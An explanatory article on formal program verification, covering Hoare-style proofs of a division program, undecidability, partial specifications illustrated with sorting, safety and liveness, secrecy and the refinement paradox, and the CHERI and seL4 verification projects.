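# Formal verification against partial specifications, and its limits for systems that are not specified in full

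## What it means to prove that a program meets its specification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program or an electronic circuit behaves as a written specification requires. Chip makers apply it to circuit designs, and programmers have applied it to compilers, operating-system kernels and cryptographic libraries, where one mistake can be expensive or dangerous. At a conference in Cambridge in June 1949, Alan Turing described a way to check a large program. Robert Floyd rediscovered Turing's idea in 1967, and in 1969 Tony Hoare turned it into a system of logical rules for programs (Leroy, 2021, *How can we reason about software?*).

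A program is a finite set of written instructions for a computer. A specification is a precise statement that divides a program's possible behaviours into allowed and forbidden ones. For a program that divides whole numbers, it might require that the quotient times the divisor, plus the remainder, equals the number being divided, and that the remainder is smaller than the divisor. A formal specification is written in a language with exact rules, usually that of logic. A proof is a finite chain of steps that ends in the claim, where each step is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a rule of logic. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows those rules.

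A program can be correct only relative to a specification, and a specification can leave out things the program's users care about.

### Proofs and tests

A test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the right answer, which shows whether the program is correct for that input only. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10^19. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

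Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, made the same calculation for a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds, but trying all 2^54 of them would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its working life. But nobody knew in advance which ones users would ask for, so they wanted every one to be right. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none.

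Taken literally, the verdict is too strong, because testing every possible input does prove that a function's results are correct. A function of two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a programmer can try them all. When there are too many cases to try, Dijkstra saw only one way forward, which was to reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. School algebra already works like this. We prove that (a + b)(a − b) = a² − b² by reasoning with letters that stand for all numbers, not by trying individual numbers.

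Dijkstra's second argument was about program size. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability roughly p^N. A program with a thousand components, each 99.9 per cent likely to be correct, therefore has only about a 37 per cent chance of being correct.

### Hoare's division program

Turing compared his method to checking a long addition. Someone who sees only the final sum has to check everything at one sitting, because of the carries. If the totals of the separate columns are also written down, the checker can check each column separately. Turing proposed that a programmer similarly supply assertions about the state of the machine at chosen points in a program, which a checker can verify one by one.

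Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, gave such assertions a compact notation. In its modern form a Hoare triple looks like this:

{P} C {Q}

In the triple {P} C {Q}, C is a piece of program, P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. The triple means that if P is true before C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For instance, {x ≤ 9} x := x + 1 {x ≤ 10} holds, where := assigns the value of the expression on its right to the variable on its left.

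Hoare's example divides x by y by repeated subtraction:

```
q := 0
r := x
while r ≥ y do
    r := r − y
    q := q + 1
```

The precondition is that x and y are nonnegative integers. The postcondition is that x = q·y + r, with 0 ≤ r < y. (Hoare wrote the precondition as "true" because all his variables ranged over nonnegative integers.) For example, dividing 17 by 5 gives q = 3 and r = 2.

| Subtractions so far | q | r | q·y + r |
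|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 17 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 17 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 17 |

After the third subtraction r is less than 5, the loop ends, and the answer is 3 with remainder 2.

That is only a test. The general claim is harder to prove because the number of times the loop repeats depends on x and y, and no one can follow every repetition. The last column of the table shows that q·y + r stays the same while q and r change. This suggests using a loop invariant, which is a statement that is true when a loop begins and still true after every repetition. The invariant for this program is x = q·y + r, with r ≥ 0. The proof has three steps.

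1. *The invariant holds at the start.* After the first two instructions q is 0 and r is x, so q·y + r = 0·y + x = x. And r ≥ 0 because x ≥ 0.
2. *Each repetition preserves it.* Suppose that the invariant holds and that the loop goes round again, which happens only if r ≥ y. The new remainder is r − y, which is at least 0. The new quotient is q + 1. Then (q + 1)·y + (r − y) = q·y + r, which is still x.
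3. *At the end it yields the postcondition.* The loop stops only when r ≥ y is false, that is, when r < y. Put that beside the invariant and we have x = q·y + r with 0 ≤ r < y.

This covers every pair of inputs, and it did so without running anything.

Hoare aimed to make each step so mechanical that it needs no insight. His rule for assignment works backwards. The condition that must hold before x := e for Q to hold after it is Q with every x replaced by e. For the loop invariant to hold after the loop body, the condition that must hold before the body is found by replacing q by q + 1 in the invariant, and then r by r − y. This gives x = (q + 1)·y + (r − y) with r − y ≥ 0, which follows by arithmetic from the old invariant and r ≥ y, as in step 2. Other rules join consecutive instructions and let a prover strengthen a precondition or weaken a postcondition. The rule for loops generalizes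 the argument above. If the body of a loop preserves a statement I whenever the loop condition B is true, and I holds before the loop, then I and "not B" hold after it.

Hoare's full proof of a five-instruction program takes twelve lines, and he called it "excessively tedious". Dijkstra proved a one-line search loop correct in his notes, then wrote that "the pomp and length of the above proof infuriate me as well".

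### When the program does not stop

If y is 0, the condition r ≥ 0 is true. Each pass subtracts 0 from r and adds 1 to q, so r never changes and the program never stops. No result could satisfy the postcondition anyway, since no r is both at least 0 and below 0.

The proof is still valid, and the triple is true for y = 0 as well, because a triple claims only that the postcondition holds if the program ends, and here the program never ends. Computer scientists call this guarantee partial correctness. On its own it can be of little value, since a program that just loops forever is partially correct with respect to every postcondition.

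Total correctness is the stronger guarantee that, whenever the precondition holds at the start, the program stops and the postcondition then holds. For division, this requires a stronger precondition, y > 0, and an argument that the loop ends. The remainder r is a whole number that falls by at least 1 at each repetition and never drops below 0, so the loop can repeat at most x times. A quantity that falls in this way is called a loop variant. Turing had already asked for one in 1949, and Floyd's version of the division program includes both the condition Y > 0 and a decreasing measure. Hoare knew that his rules gave no basis for proving termination. A program may also fail to finish because it runs out of storage or exceeds the machine's number range. For these failures, he thought it better to prove that the program is correct if it finishes, and to let the machine give a warning when it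 hits a limit.

Termination is easy to prove for division, but it can be much harder for other programs. Consider a program that checks the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on, and stops at the first one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. Its partial correctness is easy to see, because if it stops, it has found an odd perfect number. But it stops if and only if an odd perfect number exists, and whether one exists is a famously hard problem in number theory.

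### Four kinds of tool

Few people now write such proofs by hand. Most use tools, which fall into several families that differ in how much they can prove and how much work they leave to the user.

Type systems are the most familiar, since most programmers use one daily. The programmer declares, or the compiler works out, what kind of value each variable holds, and the compiler rejects any program that might, say, divide a number by a piece of text. The check is automatic and quick, and it covers all runs. It usually proves only shallow properties, though. If a programmer swapped q and r when returning the result of a division, an ordinary type checker would miss the mistake because both are integers. Type checkers also reject some harmless programs, such as one that would add a number to a piece of text only under a condition that never occurs. Some languages have much richer types, called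 dependent types, which can express "a whole number below y", but the programmer may then have to supply a proof that r is one.

A model checker checks a property by exploring every state that a formal model of the system can reach. The user writes the model, a mathematical description normally with finitely many states, and the property, often in a temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" and "eventually". The user often has little else to do. Given Hoare's program on 8-bit numbers, where 255 + 1 wraps round to 0, a model checker would find that the states repeat in a cycle when y = 0, and it could show the user that run. Every extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states, which limits the size of the systems that can be checked. Symbolic methods handle whole groups of states at once, but even they typically reach their limit at a few hundred bits, so the user must often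 reduce the system to its essentials first.

Solver-based verifiers automate Hoare's method. In Filliâtre's *Euclidean division*, a version of the program for a verifier called Why3, the programmer supplies the code, the precondition (the divisor is above 0), the postcondition, the loop invariant and the variant. Why3 computes purely logical formulas from these and passes them to automatic provers. If the provers establish all the formulas, the program is totally correct. In 1967, Floyd had already suggested that a programmer might annotate only the entrances and one point in each innermost loop and leave the rest to a machine. The hard part for the user is the invariant. If it omits "r ≥ 0", the proof fails even though the program is still correct, because nothing else implies that the final remainder is not negative. Filliâtre also gives Hoare's original version, marked as possibly non-terminating,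 and notes that the proof does not need two of Hoare's nine axioms of arithmetic, the commutativity and associativity of multiplication.

With a proof assistant such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or Lean, the user builds the proof interactively. The user states the theorem, then types commands that split it into cases, apply induction or invoke an earlier lemma. The assistant carries out each command and displays what remains to be proved. Proof assistants can express almost any claim about a program that a mathematician could state, including claims far beyond what automatic provers can handle. They also require the most work from the user, who has to understand in detail why the program works and justify even the steps that a human reader would accept as obvious.

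### Why anyone should believe the proof

All these tools are programs and may contain bugs. The usual remedy is to separate finding a proof from checking it. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, distinguishes the proof document, the high-level script that a user gives to the proof assistant, from the proof object, the low-level construction in which every step applies a rule of the logic. A system meets the de Bruijn criterion, named after the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, if a small independent program can check its proofs. The checker reads only the proof object. Someone who distrusts the prover can write their own checker, and then doesn't need to trust the way the proof was found.

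The part of a proof checker that has to be trusted can be very small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system for settings where an untrusted supplier must send machine code together with a proof that it is safe to run. The recipient has to trust fewer than 2,700 lines, so one person can read them all. Naskrecki, in *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, describes the engineering goal as concentrating trust rather than abolishing it. The trusted code still has to be checked, because checkers do have faults. For example, Carneiro's (2025) work to verify a checker for Lean, described in *Lean4Lean*, uncovered one soundness bug, a flaw that can let a checker accept a false theorem, and led to its repair.

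A checker also cannot establish that the theorem is the one its reader had in mind. For high-risk cases, such as proofs from "unaligned AI", Lean's reference manual recommends that recipients write their own theorem statement. A tool then builds the submitted proof in isolation, has it rechecked outside that environment, and confirms that the proved statement matches the recipient's.

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs of programs would never play the part in software engineering that proofs play in mathematics, where confidence in a theorem owes much to the people who read and discuss it. Proof checkers seem to me to answer much of this objection, because they can check the long, dull proofs that no colleague would read. The three also complained that real programs keep changing and that their specifications are complex,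 and a better checker solves neither problem.

### Rice's theorem

No single procedure can take any program and any specification and always determine whether the program meets the specification. This follows from a theorem that Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. The theorem was about sets of numbers, but computer scientists now usually state it for programs. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can always determine, correctly and in finite time, whether an arbitrary program has the property.

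No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it divides correctly for all x ≥ 0 and y > 0. Suppose a procedure D could. For any program M and any input to it, we could build a program N that, given x and y, runs M on that input, discards the result, and then performs Hoare's division. N divides correctly if M stops, but never reaches the division if M runs forever, so we could learn whether M stops by applying D to N. Turing's work in the 1930s established that no procedure can determine this for every M and every input, so D cannot exist. Partial correctness is undecidable for the same reason. If N instead returns a wrong answer after running M, it is partially correct exactly when M never stops, so a procedure that decided partial correctness would also determine whether M stops.

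Rice's theorem concerns a single procedure that must work for all programs. It does not rule out proofs about particular programs, such as the three-step proof above that Hoare's division program is correct. Rice himself noted that there will of course be "special methods for particular functions". The theorem also does not cover properties of how a program runs, as opposed to what it computes. LessWrong's *Rice's theorem* gives the example of whether a program halts within five steps, which anyone can check by running it for five steps. Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so exhaustive search could settle every question in principle, but even a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 states, which is too many to search.

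A verifier cannot always reach a verdict. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, define a verifier as a procedure that always finishes and returns either "true" or "don't know". It is sound if "true" is never wrong. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that returned "don't know" for every program would be sound. By their version of Rice's theorem, no sound verifier can also confirm every true claim about what programs compute, unless the claims are trivial ones that hold of all programs or of none. So a "don't know" is not evidence of a bug, since the program may be right for a reason that the tool could not find.

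For any sound proof system whose proofs a machine can check, there are some programs that the system can prove neither correct nor incorrect at division. If it could always prove one or the other, a computer could list all possible proofs until it found the one it needed. That would be the procedure D, which cannot exist. Programmers rarely write such programs on purpose, but even a short program can raise a very hard question. A search for an odd perfect number takes only a few lines, and no one knows whether it would ever finish.

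Checking a finished proof, by contrast, always ends, because the proof is a finite text that a proof checker can go through line by line. Cousot and colleagues drew a related distinction between checking an assertion about a program and finding one. They proved that when the range of possible assertions is infinite, no general method turns a reasonable verifier into an equally powerful tool that finds the assertions by itself. For Hoare's program, somebody had to find the assertion x = q·y + r, and the remaining steps of the proof were arithmetic.

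## What makes a specification partial

Hoare's specification of division has a gap. The following program meets it:

```
x := 0
y := 1
q := 0
r := 0
```

The program always stops. Afterwards x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y, because 0 = 0·1 + 0 and 0 ≤ 0 < 1. The program is therefore totally correct, yet using it to divide 17 by 5 gives 0 with remainder 0. The postcondition refers to the final values of x and y, and it allows a program to change them. If the specification also requires x and y to keep their original values, this program no longer meets it. Hoare's own program never changes x or y, so it meets the stronger specification too.

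We can describe this kind of gap exactly with sets. For now, a behaviour is an input together with the output that a program gives for it, and a specification is the set S of behaviours it allows. Let I, for "intention", be the set of behaviours that the program's users would accept, and let T be the set of behaviours the program actually has. A correctness proof establishes that everything in T is also in S, written T ⊆ S, but the users want T ⊆ I.

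A specification S is partial if it allows behaviours outside I, the set of intended behaviours. In the simplest case S also contains all of I, so every good program passes and some bad ones do too. S is wrong if it excludes some of I, and then it may reject good programs. A specification can be both partial and wrong. Suppose someone specifies sorting by requiring each number in the output to be smaller than the next, forgetting that numbers can repeat. For the input (2,1,2), this excludes the right output, (1,2,2), and allows (1,2,3), which contains a number that was not in the input.

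The definition treats I as a settled set, but often it isn't. People can read S, but they can learn about I only by asking what users would accept, and users may disagree or change their minds. According to Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, real systems have many partial specifications that do not match one another. Dijkstra, in *A position paper on Software Reliability*, used "correctness" only for whether a program meets its specification, which mathematics can in principle settle. He did not consider it a scientific question whether such a program is also "pleasant" to use in some ill-understood environment, though he refused to call either question more important. We can hope to prove T ⊆ S, but we cannot prove S ⊆ I while nobody has written I down. Showing that a specification is partial is easier, since it takes only one behaviour that S allows and everybody rejects, such as 17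 divided by 5 giving 0.

### Sorting three numbers

If we consider only outputs that consist of three numbers from 1 to 3, a sorting program given the input (3,1,2) has 27 possible outputs. One natural requirement is that the output be in order, with no number greater than the next. Ten outputs satisfy it: 111, 112, 113, 122, 123, 133, 222, 223, 233 and 333. Another is that the output be a permutation of the input, which means the same numbers in some arrangement. Six outputs satisfy this requirement.

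| Requirement | Outputs allowed for (3,1,2) | A useless program that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | Any program |
| In order | 10 | Always return (1,1,1) |
| A permutation of the input | 6 | Return the input unchanged |
| Both | 1 | None |

Each requirement on its own is a partial specification of sorting, and a program that doesn't sort can meet it. Together, the requirements allow only the output (1,2,3).

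If the input is the numbers from 1 to 10 in some shuffled order, there are 10^10 candidate outputs. Of these, 92,378 are in order, 3,628,800 are permutations of the input, and again only one is both. "In order" is now much the stricter requirement, whereas for three numbers it was the looser one. But these counts are a poor guide to how useful a requirement is. A shuffled address list still contains all the addresses, so it is more useful than an ordered list of the wrong ones.

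### Ties, running time and memory

Programs often sort records, and two records can have the same key. Suppose records A, B and C have the keys 2, 1 and 2. Requiring the output to be in order and a permutation of the input allows two results, B A C and B C A. A stable sort keeps records with equal keys in their original order, so it must return B A C. If ten records all share one key, the first two requirements allow 3,628,800 outputs, and adding stability leaves only one.

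The C++ sorting function std::sort is not required to be stable. *For what inputs is std::sort unstable?* (2020) gives a list of 31 numbers to be sorted only by whether they are even or odd. The even numbers appear in the order 0, 0, 2, but std::sort in libc++, a widely used C++ library, returns them in the order 0, 2, 0.

Users may come to rely on an order that the specification doesn't guarantee. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022) describes how engineers at Google prepared to replace the sorting algorithm in libc++. They shuffled the data before each sort, so that equal elements would come out in a random order, and ran all of Google's tests dozens of times. A couple of thousand tests depended on how the old algorithm arranged equal elements, and fixing them took about a year. This is an example of what programmers call Hyrum's Law, after Hyrum Wright, which holds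 that if an interface has enough users, each of its observable behaviors will have somebody depending on it, whatever the contract promises.

A program can produce correct output every time and still violate a requirement on running time. The LLVM bug report *libc++ std::sort has O(n^2) worst case, standard mandates O(N log(N))* (2014) described inputs on which std::sort in libc++ was too slow. The C++ standard requires that the number of comparisons for a list of n items grow at most in proportion to n log n, even in the worst case. On lists built to be as hard as possible to sort, libc++ needed about 1.4 million comparisons for 3,200 items and 5.3 million for 6,400, so doubling the list nearly quadrupled the number of comparisons. A rival library needed about 245,000 for 6,400 items. The developers closed the report as fixed in November 2021. The standard had originally limited only the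 average number of comparisons, and the 2011 edition limited the worst case. A quicksort written to satisfy the old specification therefore violated the new one, even though its code had not changed.

In the Google engineers' benchmarks, the stable version of the C++ sort was 10 to 15 per cent slower than the ordinary one and needed extra memory proportional to the length of the list. A user who asks for stability may therefore have to relax a limit on time or memory.

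### Can a specification be complete?

In *Is a formal specification complete?*, a set of Cambridge lecture notes on hardware, Greaves observes that a list of assertions may still allow all sorts of behaviours the designer knows are wrong. The designer can keep adding assertions, so Greaves asks when to stop. He suggests one might call a specification complete if it describes all observable behaviour.

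A specification can be complete relative to a fixed list of things to observe, but there does not seem to be a final list. For example, "in order and a permutation of the input" completely specifies sorting numbers if only the output is observed, but not if running time or memory use is observed too. Paulson (2025), in *Program verification is not all-or-nothing*, makes much the same point about practice, where people are always coming up with new features of a system and new properties to prove of them. He thinks verifying an algorithm is different, because an algorithm is a mathematical object and the theorem to be proved can be stated once and for all.

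### Similar notions

Partial correctness, despite its similar name, concerns whether the program stops. The program that always returns (1,1,1) is totally correct with respect to the specification "in order", so a program can be totally correct against a very partial specification. A program that sorts most lists correctly but loops forever on some is only partially correct, even if the specification describes exactly the outputs that users want.

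A specification may also allow several outputs because any of them would do. If a route planner may return any shortest route, S may have several members for a given journey, but they all lie in I, so the specification isn't partial. C++ similarly leaves the order of equal elements open, on the principle that programs should not incur overhead for features they do not use. For the teams at Google whose tests broke, the same specification was partial, because S allowed orders that were outside their I.

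Abstraction means leaving out detail on purpose. Wayne, who teaches formal specification, describes a component that receives messages and has a subsystem for handling bad ones. If that subsystem is not under study, the specification can state only that the component either handles the message normally or handles an error. One step in the specification then stands for many sequences of steps in the real system, which is harmless if the users would accept any of them. For instance, leaving out running time does little harm in a specification for a report printed overnight, but it would make a specification for a car's brakes partial.

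A specification constrains a program only on inputs that satisfy its precondition. When P does not hold at the start, the triple {P} C {Q} is true whatever C does, even if it returns nonsense, crashes, or deletes files. S therefore contains every possible behaviour on those inputs. The precondition makes the caller responsible for avoiding them, and nothing is lost if no one ever supplies one. The specification is partial at exactly the inputs that violate P but are supplied anyway.

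The C++ sort has a precondition that is easy to break. If the caller provides a comparison function, it must behave like "less than", so no element may come before itself. Someone who writes "less than or equal" breaks this rule. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* describes what this can cause in libc++. Lists of up to 30 simple items went through insertion sort, which works even with a bad comparison, but a list of 31 went through quicksort, which could read past the end of the data and crash. Programmers who tested with short lists saw no problem.

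Even a list of decimal numbers can break the precondition. Computers represent the result of an undefined calculation as NaN ("not a number"). Every comparison with NaN is false, so a sorting program has to treat NaN as equal to both 3 and 4, although 3 and 4 are not equal. A proof that the sort is correct for every list that satisfies the precondition does not cover a list that contains NaN.

### Why separate proofs add up

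Suppose one person proves that a program's output is always in order, so T ⊆ S₁, and another proves that it is always a permutation of the input, so T ⊆ S₂. It follows without further proof that T ⊆ S₁ ∩ S₂, the set of behaviours whose output is both in order and a permutation of the input. For the input (3,1,2), 10 of the 27 outputs are in order, 6 are permutations of the input, and only (1,2,3) is both.

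The two people can work years apart and use different tools. A type checker may already have established that the program returns a list of numbers, and someone can later prove the remaining properties with a proof assistant. Paulson describes a seminar speaker who drew the knowledge gained from testing as a gently rising curve, and that from verification as a line that stayed flat until the verification succeeded. He objects that someone who proves the properties of a sorting program one at a time knows more after each proof.

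The argument works only if both proofs are about the same program. If a programmer rewrites the sort to make it stable, someone has to prove again that its output is in order. Preconditions also accumulate. If the proof of order assumes that the list contains no NaN, and the proof about permutations assumes that it has fewer than a million entries, we have both results only for lists that satisfy both assumptions.

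Two requirements can contradict each other, which makes S₁ ∩ S₂ empty for some inputs. No program can give an answer for those inputs that meets both requirements. So if a program stops on an input and provably meets both requirements there, that is also evidence that the requirements are compatible.

### Safety and liveness

An input and an output are not enough to describe programs such as operating systems, which run indefinitely and respond to requests as they go. Computer scientists therefore often define a behaviour as a whole execution, or trace, which is the sequence of states the program passes through. A property is then a set of traces, and a program has the property if all its traces are in the set. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) use only infinite traces, and treat a program that stops as one that repeats its final state forever.

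A safety property requires that something bad never happens. For example, two processes must never write to the same file at the same moment. Partial correctness is also a safety property, where the bad thing is stopping with a wrong result. Every violation of a safety property happens at a definite point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. More exactly, a property P is a safety property exactly when every trace not in P has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a trace in P.

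A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that the program stops or that every request gets a response. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite beginning of an execution can be continued to an execution in P.

A test that runs for a finite time can reveal a violation of a safety property, but it can never refute a liveness property, because the required event might still happen later. "Every request gets a response within one second" is a safety property, because a second without a response violates it. "Every request eventually gets a response" is a liveness property, and it allows any finite delay. A program that does nothing often satisfies a specification with only safety properties. For example, a printer driver that never prints satisfies the requirement that it never mix up two people's documents.

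Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let P′ be the set of traces whose finite beginnings can all be continued into P. P′ is a safety property that contains P. Let L be the set of traces that are in P or outside P′. The traces in both P′ and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. Any continuation in P is also in L, and if there is none, every continuation lies outside P′ and is therefore in L.

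Total correctness, for example, is the intersection of partial correctness, a safety property, and termination, a liveness property. The proof of Hoare's division program used the loop invariant for partial correctness and the loop variant for termination. In general, safety proofs use invariants, and liveness proofs use some quantity that cannot decrease forever. Other splits are possible, since Alpern and Schneider also showed that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided there are at least two states.

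### Secrets

Some requirements cannot be expressed as a set of acceptable traces. Suppose a company prints a list of its staff, sorted by department and without their salaries. Ana and Ben work in the same department, and the sort specification allows ties in any order. Three programs that meet this specification print the two names as follows.

| Program | If Ana earns more | If Ben earns more |
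|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical order | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben |
| Coin toss | Either order | Either order |
| Higher earner first | Ana, Ben | Ben, Ana |

Anyone who sees the list and knows how the last program works can tell who earns more. The other two programs do not reveal this. We cannot rule out the leak by forbidding particular behaviours without also ruling out the coin-toss program, which is acceptable. There are four possible behaviours, since either person may earn more and either name may come first. The coin-toss program has all four, so the specification must allow them all. The program that puts the higher earner first has only two of the four, so it is allowed too. A behaviour such as "Ana earns more, and the list puts Ana first" is a leak only if the program would have printed something else had Ben earned more.

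*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave requirements of this kind their name. A property is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of such sets. A program satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all the program's traces is one of its members, so a hyperproperty allows or forbids whole programs rather than single runs. The best-known example is noninterference, which requires that the commands of users with a high security clearance not affect what users with a low clearance observe. For such requirements, the intention I has to be a set of acceptable programs, and a specification is partial if it allows a program outside that set.

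Hyperproperties can express performance requirements as well as secrecy. A company may promise that its mean response time over all runs is at most one second. Whether a run of 1.6 seconds is acceptable depends on the other runs. If the only other run takes 0.2 seconds, the mean is 0.9 seconds and the company keeps its promise.

### The refinement paradox

Programmers often start from a loose specification and add detail in stages until a computer can execute it. Each version must refine the one before, which means that it allows no behaviour that the previous version forbids. The behaviours it allows are therefore a subset of those its predecessor allows, so every later version has any property that the first specification had.

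The list of staff shows how refinement can fail to keep a secret. If we read the specification that allows either order as a program that might print either one, whoever earns more, then its output doesn't reveal who does. Always printing the higher earner first only removes some of the program's behaviours, so it is a valid refinement, but it reveals who earns more. Clarkson and Schneider give an even smaller example, a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. One refinement of it always outputs h. Refinement can also raise the mean response time, by removing the run that takes 0.2 seconds and keeping the one that takes 1.6.

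A program can be refined correctly under the usual rules and still reveal a secret that the original program kept hidden. Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox. In *The Shadow Knows*, Morgan (2007) gives the example of a program with a visible variable v and a hidden variable h. The usual rules allow a programmer to refine "choose any value for v" to "set v to h". An observer who sees v learns nothing about h from the original program, but learns its value from the refined one. Morgan (2009) gives a variant in which a secret that can have two values is replaced by one that can have only one. This is also a refinement, and the observer then knows the secret.

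The problem arises because "any" can mean two things. It can mean that the programmer is free to choose whichever value is convenient, or that an observer is not supposed to know which value the program will choose. Ordinary refinement accounts only for the first meaning.

Morgan's remedy tracks what the observer doesn't know. He adds a third variable, the shadow H, which contains the values h might still have as far as the observer can tell. If the program picks h from {0, 1, 2, 3}, H has four members. Setting v to the remainder of h divided by 2 reduces H to {0, 2} or {1, 3}, and setting v to h reduces it to a single value. A refinement in Morgan's sense must satisfy the old rules and never make H smaller than the specification would have left it. The step from "choose any value for v" to "set v to h" therefore fails. *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (Kammüller, 2024) uses Morgan's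 solution in a security framework for the proof assistant Isabelle.

This remedy requires assuming a rather strong observer. If a program sets v to h and then immediately to 0, an observer who sees only the final value of v learns nothing about h. But if the next instruction is "choose any value for v", the 0 no longer matters, and a programmer may delete the instruction that wrote it. The programmer may then refine the free choice to "leave v as it is", which exposes h. For these two everyday steps to remain valid, the original program must already count as leaking. Morgan therefore assumes that the observer sees every value v has ever had, and also which branch of the program ran.

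Another option is to choose a secrecy requirement that refinement cannot break. Clarkson and Schneider showed that these are the hyperproperties closed under subsets, meaning that every subset of an acceptable set of traces is also acceptable. One of them is observational determinism, which requires that any two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start continue to look the same. Ordinary tools can also help to check it. The prover copies the program, renames all the variables in the copy, runs the original and then the copy, and proves that if the public variables agree at the start, they also agree at the end, whatever the secrets were. Two runs of one program thus become one run of a longer program, to which Hoare's method applies. Clarkson and Schneider extended the idea to all safety-like policies whose violation shows up in some fixed number of runs.

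For the staff list, the prover would compare a run in which Ana earns more with one in which Ben does. Listing the names alphabetically passes, and listing the higher earner first fails. Ordering them by coin toss also fails because two runs can differ by chance, even though the order reveals nothing. Observational determinism therefore excludes some programs that a user would accept. The version that Clarkson and Schneider discuss also still allows a program to reveal a secret by whether it stops.

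## Why proofs of a few properties are worth having

Almost every specification of real software is partial, so almost every proof about that software leaves out something its users want. People who write such proofs anyway usually justify them roughly as follows.

1. A proof covers every input in its range, including inputs that nobody thought to test.
2. Some properties exclude whole classes of costly failure.
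3. A programmer can state those properties without describing everything the program should do.
4. A proof of a few properties can therefore remove much of a program's risk.

A proof covers every input by definition, so Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, includes strange edge cases among the things a proof takes care of. The claims that failures are serious and that the properties can be stated briefly depend on the program, so they need examples.

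The conclusion also needs a premise missing from the list, that losses from other failures do not grow as a result of the proof. Suppose memory errors in a program cost its users £70,000 a year on average, and all its other failures cost £30,000. A proof that excludes memory errors cuts the expected annual loss from £100,000 to £30,000, provided that its assumptions hold and the other losses stay the same. But those losses might grow, because users who hear that the program is verified may trust it with more valuable data, and attackers who can no longer exploit memory errors may work harder on the remaining flaws.

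### One property of a processor

Programs in C refer to memory by address, and the language does not check that an address lies inside the intended block. If a program copies 200 bytes into a block of 100, the last 100 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who chooses those bytes can sometimes take control of the program.

The CHERI project, led by the University of Cambridge and SRI International, redesigned the processor so that it can stop such a copy. Programs use capabilities instead of plain addresses. A capability holds, in 128 bits, an address and the bounds of the memory it may reach, and the processor checks those bounds at every access. An extra bit, the tag, marks a genuine capability. Programs cannot address the tag directly, and the hardware clears it whenever ordinary data overwrites a capability, so a program cannot forge one. Code may narrow a capability's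 bounds, for instance from 100 bytes to 10, but never widen them.

A single badly designed instruction could break these rules. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* describes how a team from Cambridge, Edinburgh, SRI and the chip designer Arm used Isabelle to prove that no instruction does, first for a design called CHERI-MIPS and then for Arm's prototype, Morello. They proved that, whatever code is running, the capabilities available to it never increase during normal execution.

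This is a very partial specification, since a processor that computed 2 + 2 = 5 could meet it. The property takes one sentence to state, but the proof needed an exact formal definition of the instruction set because any instruction might have violated the property. So the prover can leave most of what users want out of S, the allowed behaviours, but must still fully describe T, the behaviours the system actually has.

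The team also generated tests automatically from the Morello definition. The tests revealed bugs in Arm's original definition, in several implementations and in the team's own tools. None of these bugs affected the security properties, so a proof of those properties alone would not have exposed them.

The property is still very valuable, because a security flaw in an architecture reappears in every chip that conforms to it and is probably impossible to repair once the chips are in use. But the theorem covers only the design, and a particular chip might depart from it. A program can also misuse a capability it rightly holds, for instance by sending the contents of its own memory to the wrong person.

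### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel has full control of the hardware, so a bug there can undo the protections of every program that runs on it. A microkernel keeps the kernel small by moving services such as file systems and device drivers into ordinary programs. The microkernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and Klein, Andronick and colleagues reported in *seL4* that it performed about as well as other fast kernels of its family.

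They first proved functional correctness. They wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel does in response to each request, and a more detailed design. They then used Isabelle to prove that the design refines the specification and that the C code refines the design. The specification therefore allows every behaviour of the C code, which is the relation T ⊆ S.

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, this theorem implies, among other things, that the kernel has no buffer overflows, null pointer dereferences, memory leaks, arithmetic exceptions or undefined behaviour. The formal model of C counts such errors as failures, and the proof shows that none can occur.

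According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of C. That is about 435 lines of C per person-year, or roughly two per working day.

Functional correctness covers far more than a few properties, because the specification describes everything the kernel does for the programs that call it. But proving it made later properties easier to prove. One was integrity, which means that a program can change data only where its access rights permit. Because refinement preserves ordinary properties, the team could prove integrity from the specification without going back to the C code.

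Confidentiality, which means that a program cannot learn data it has no right to read, was harder to prove. It is a hyperproperty, and ordinary refinement can break it, a problem known as the refinement paradox, so the team needed a form of noninterference that survives refinement. They also had to remove from the specification choices that the C code might have made based on secret data.

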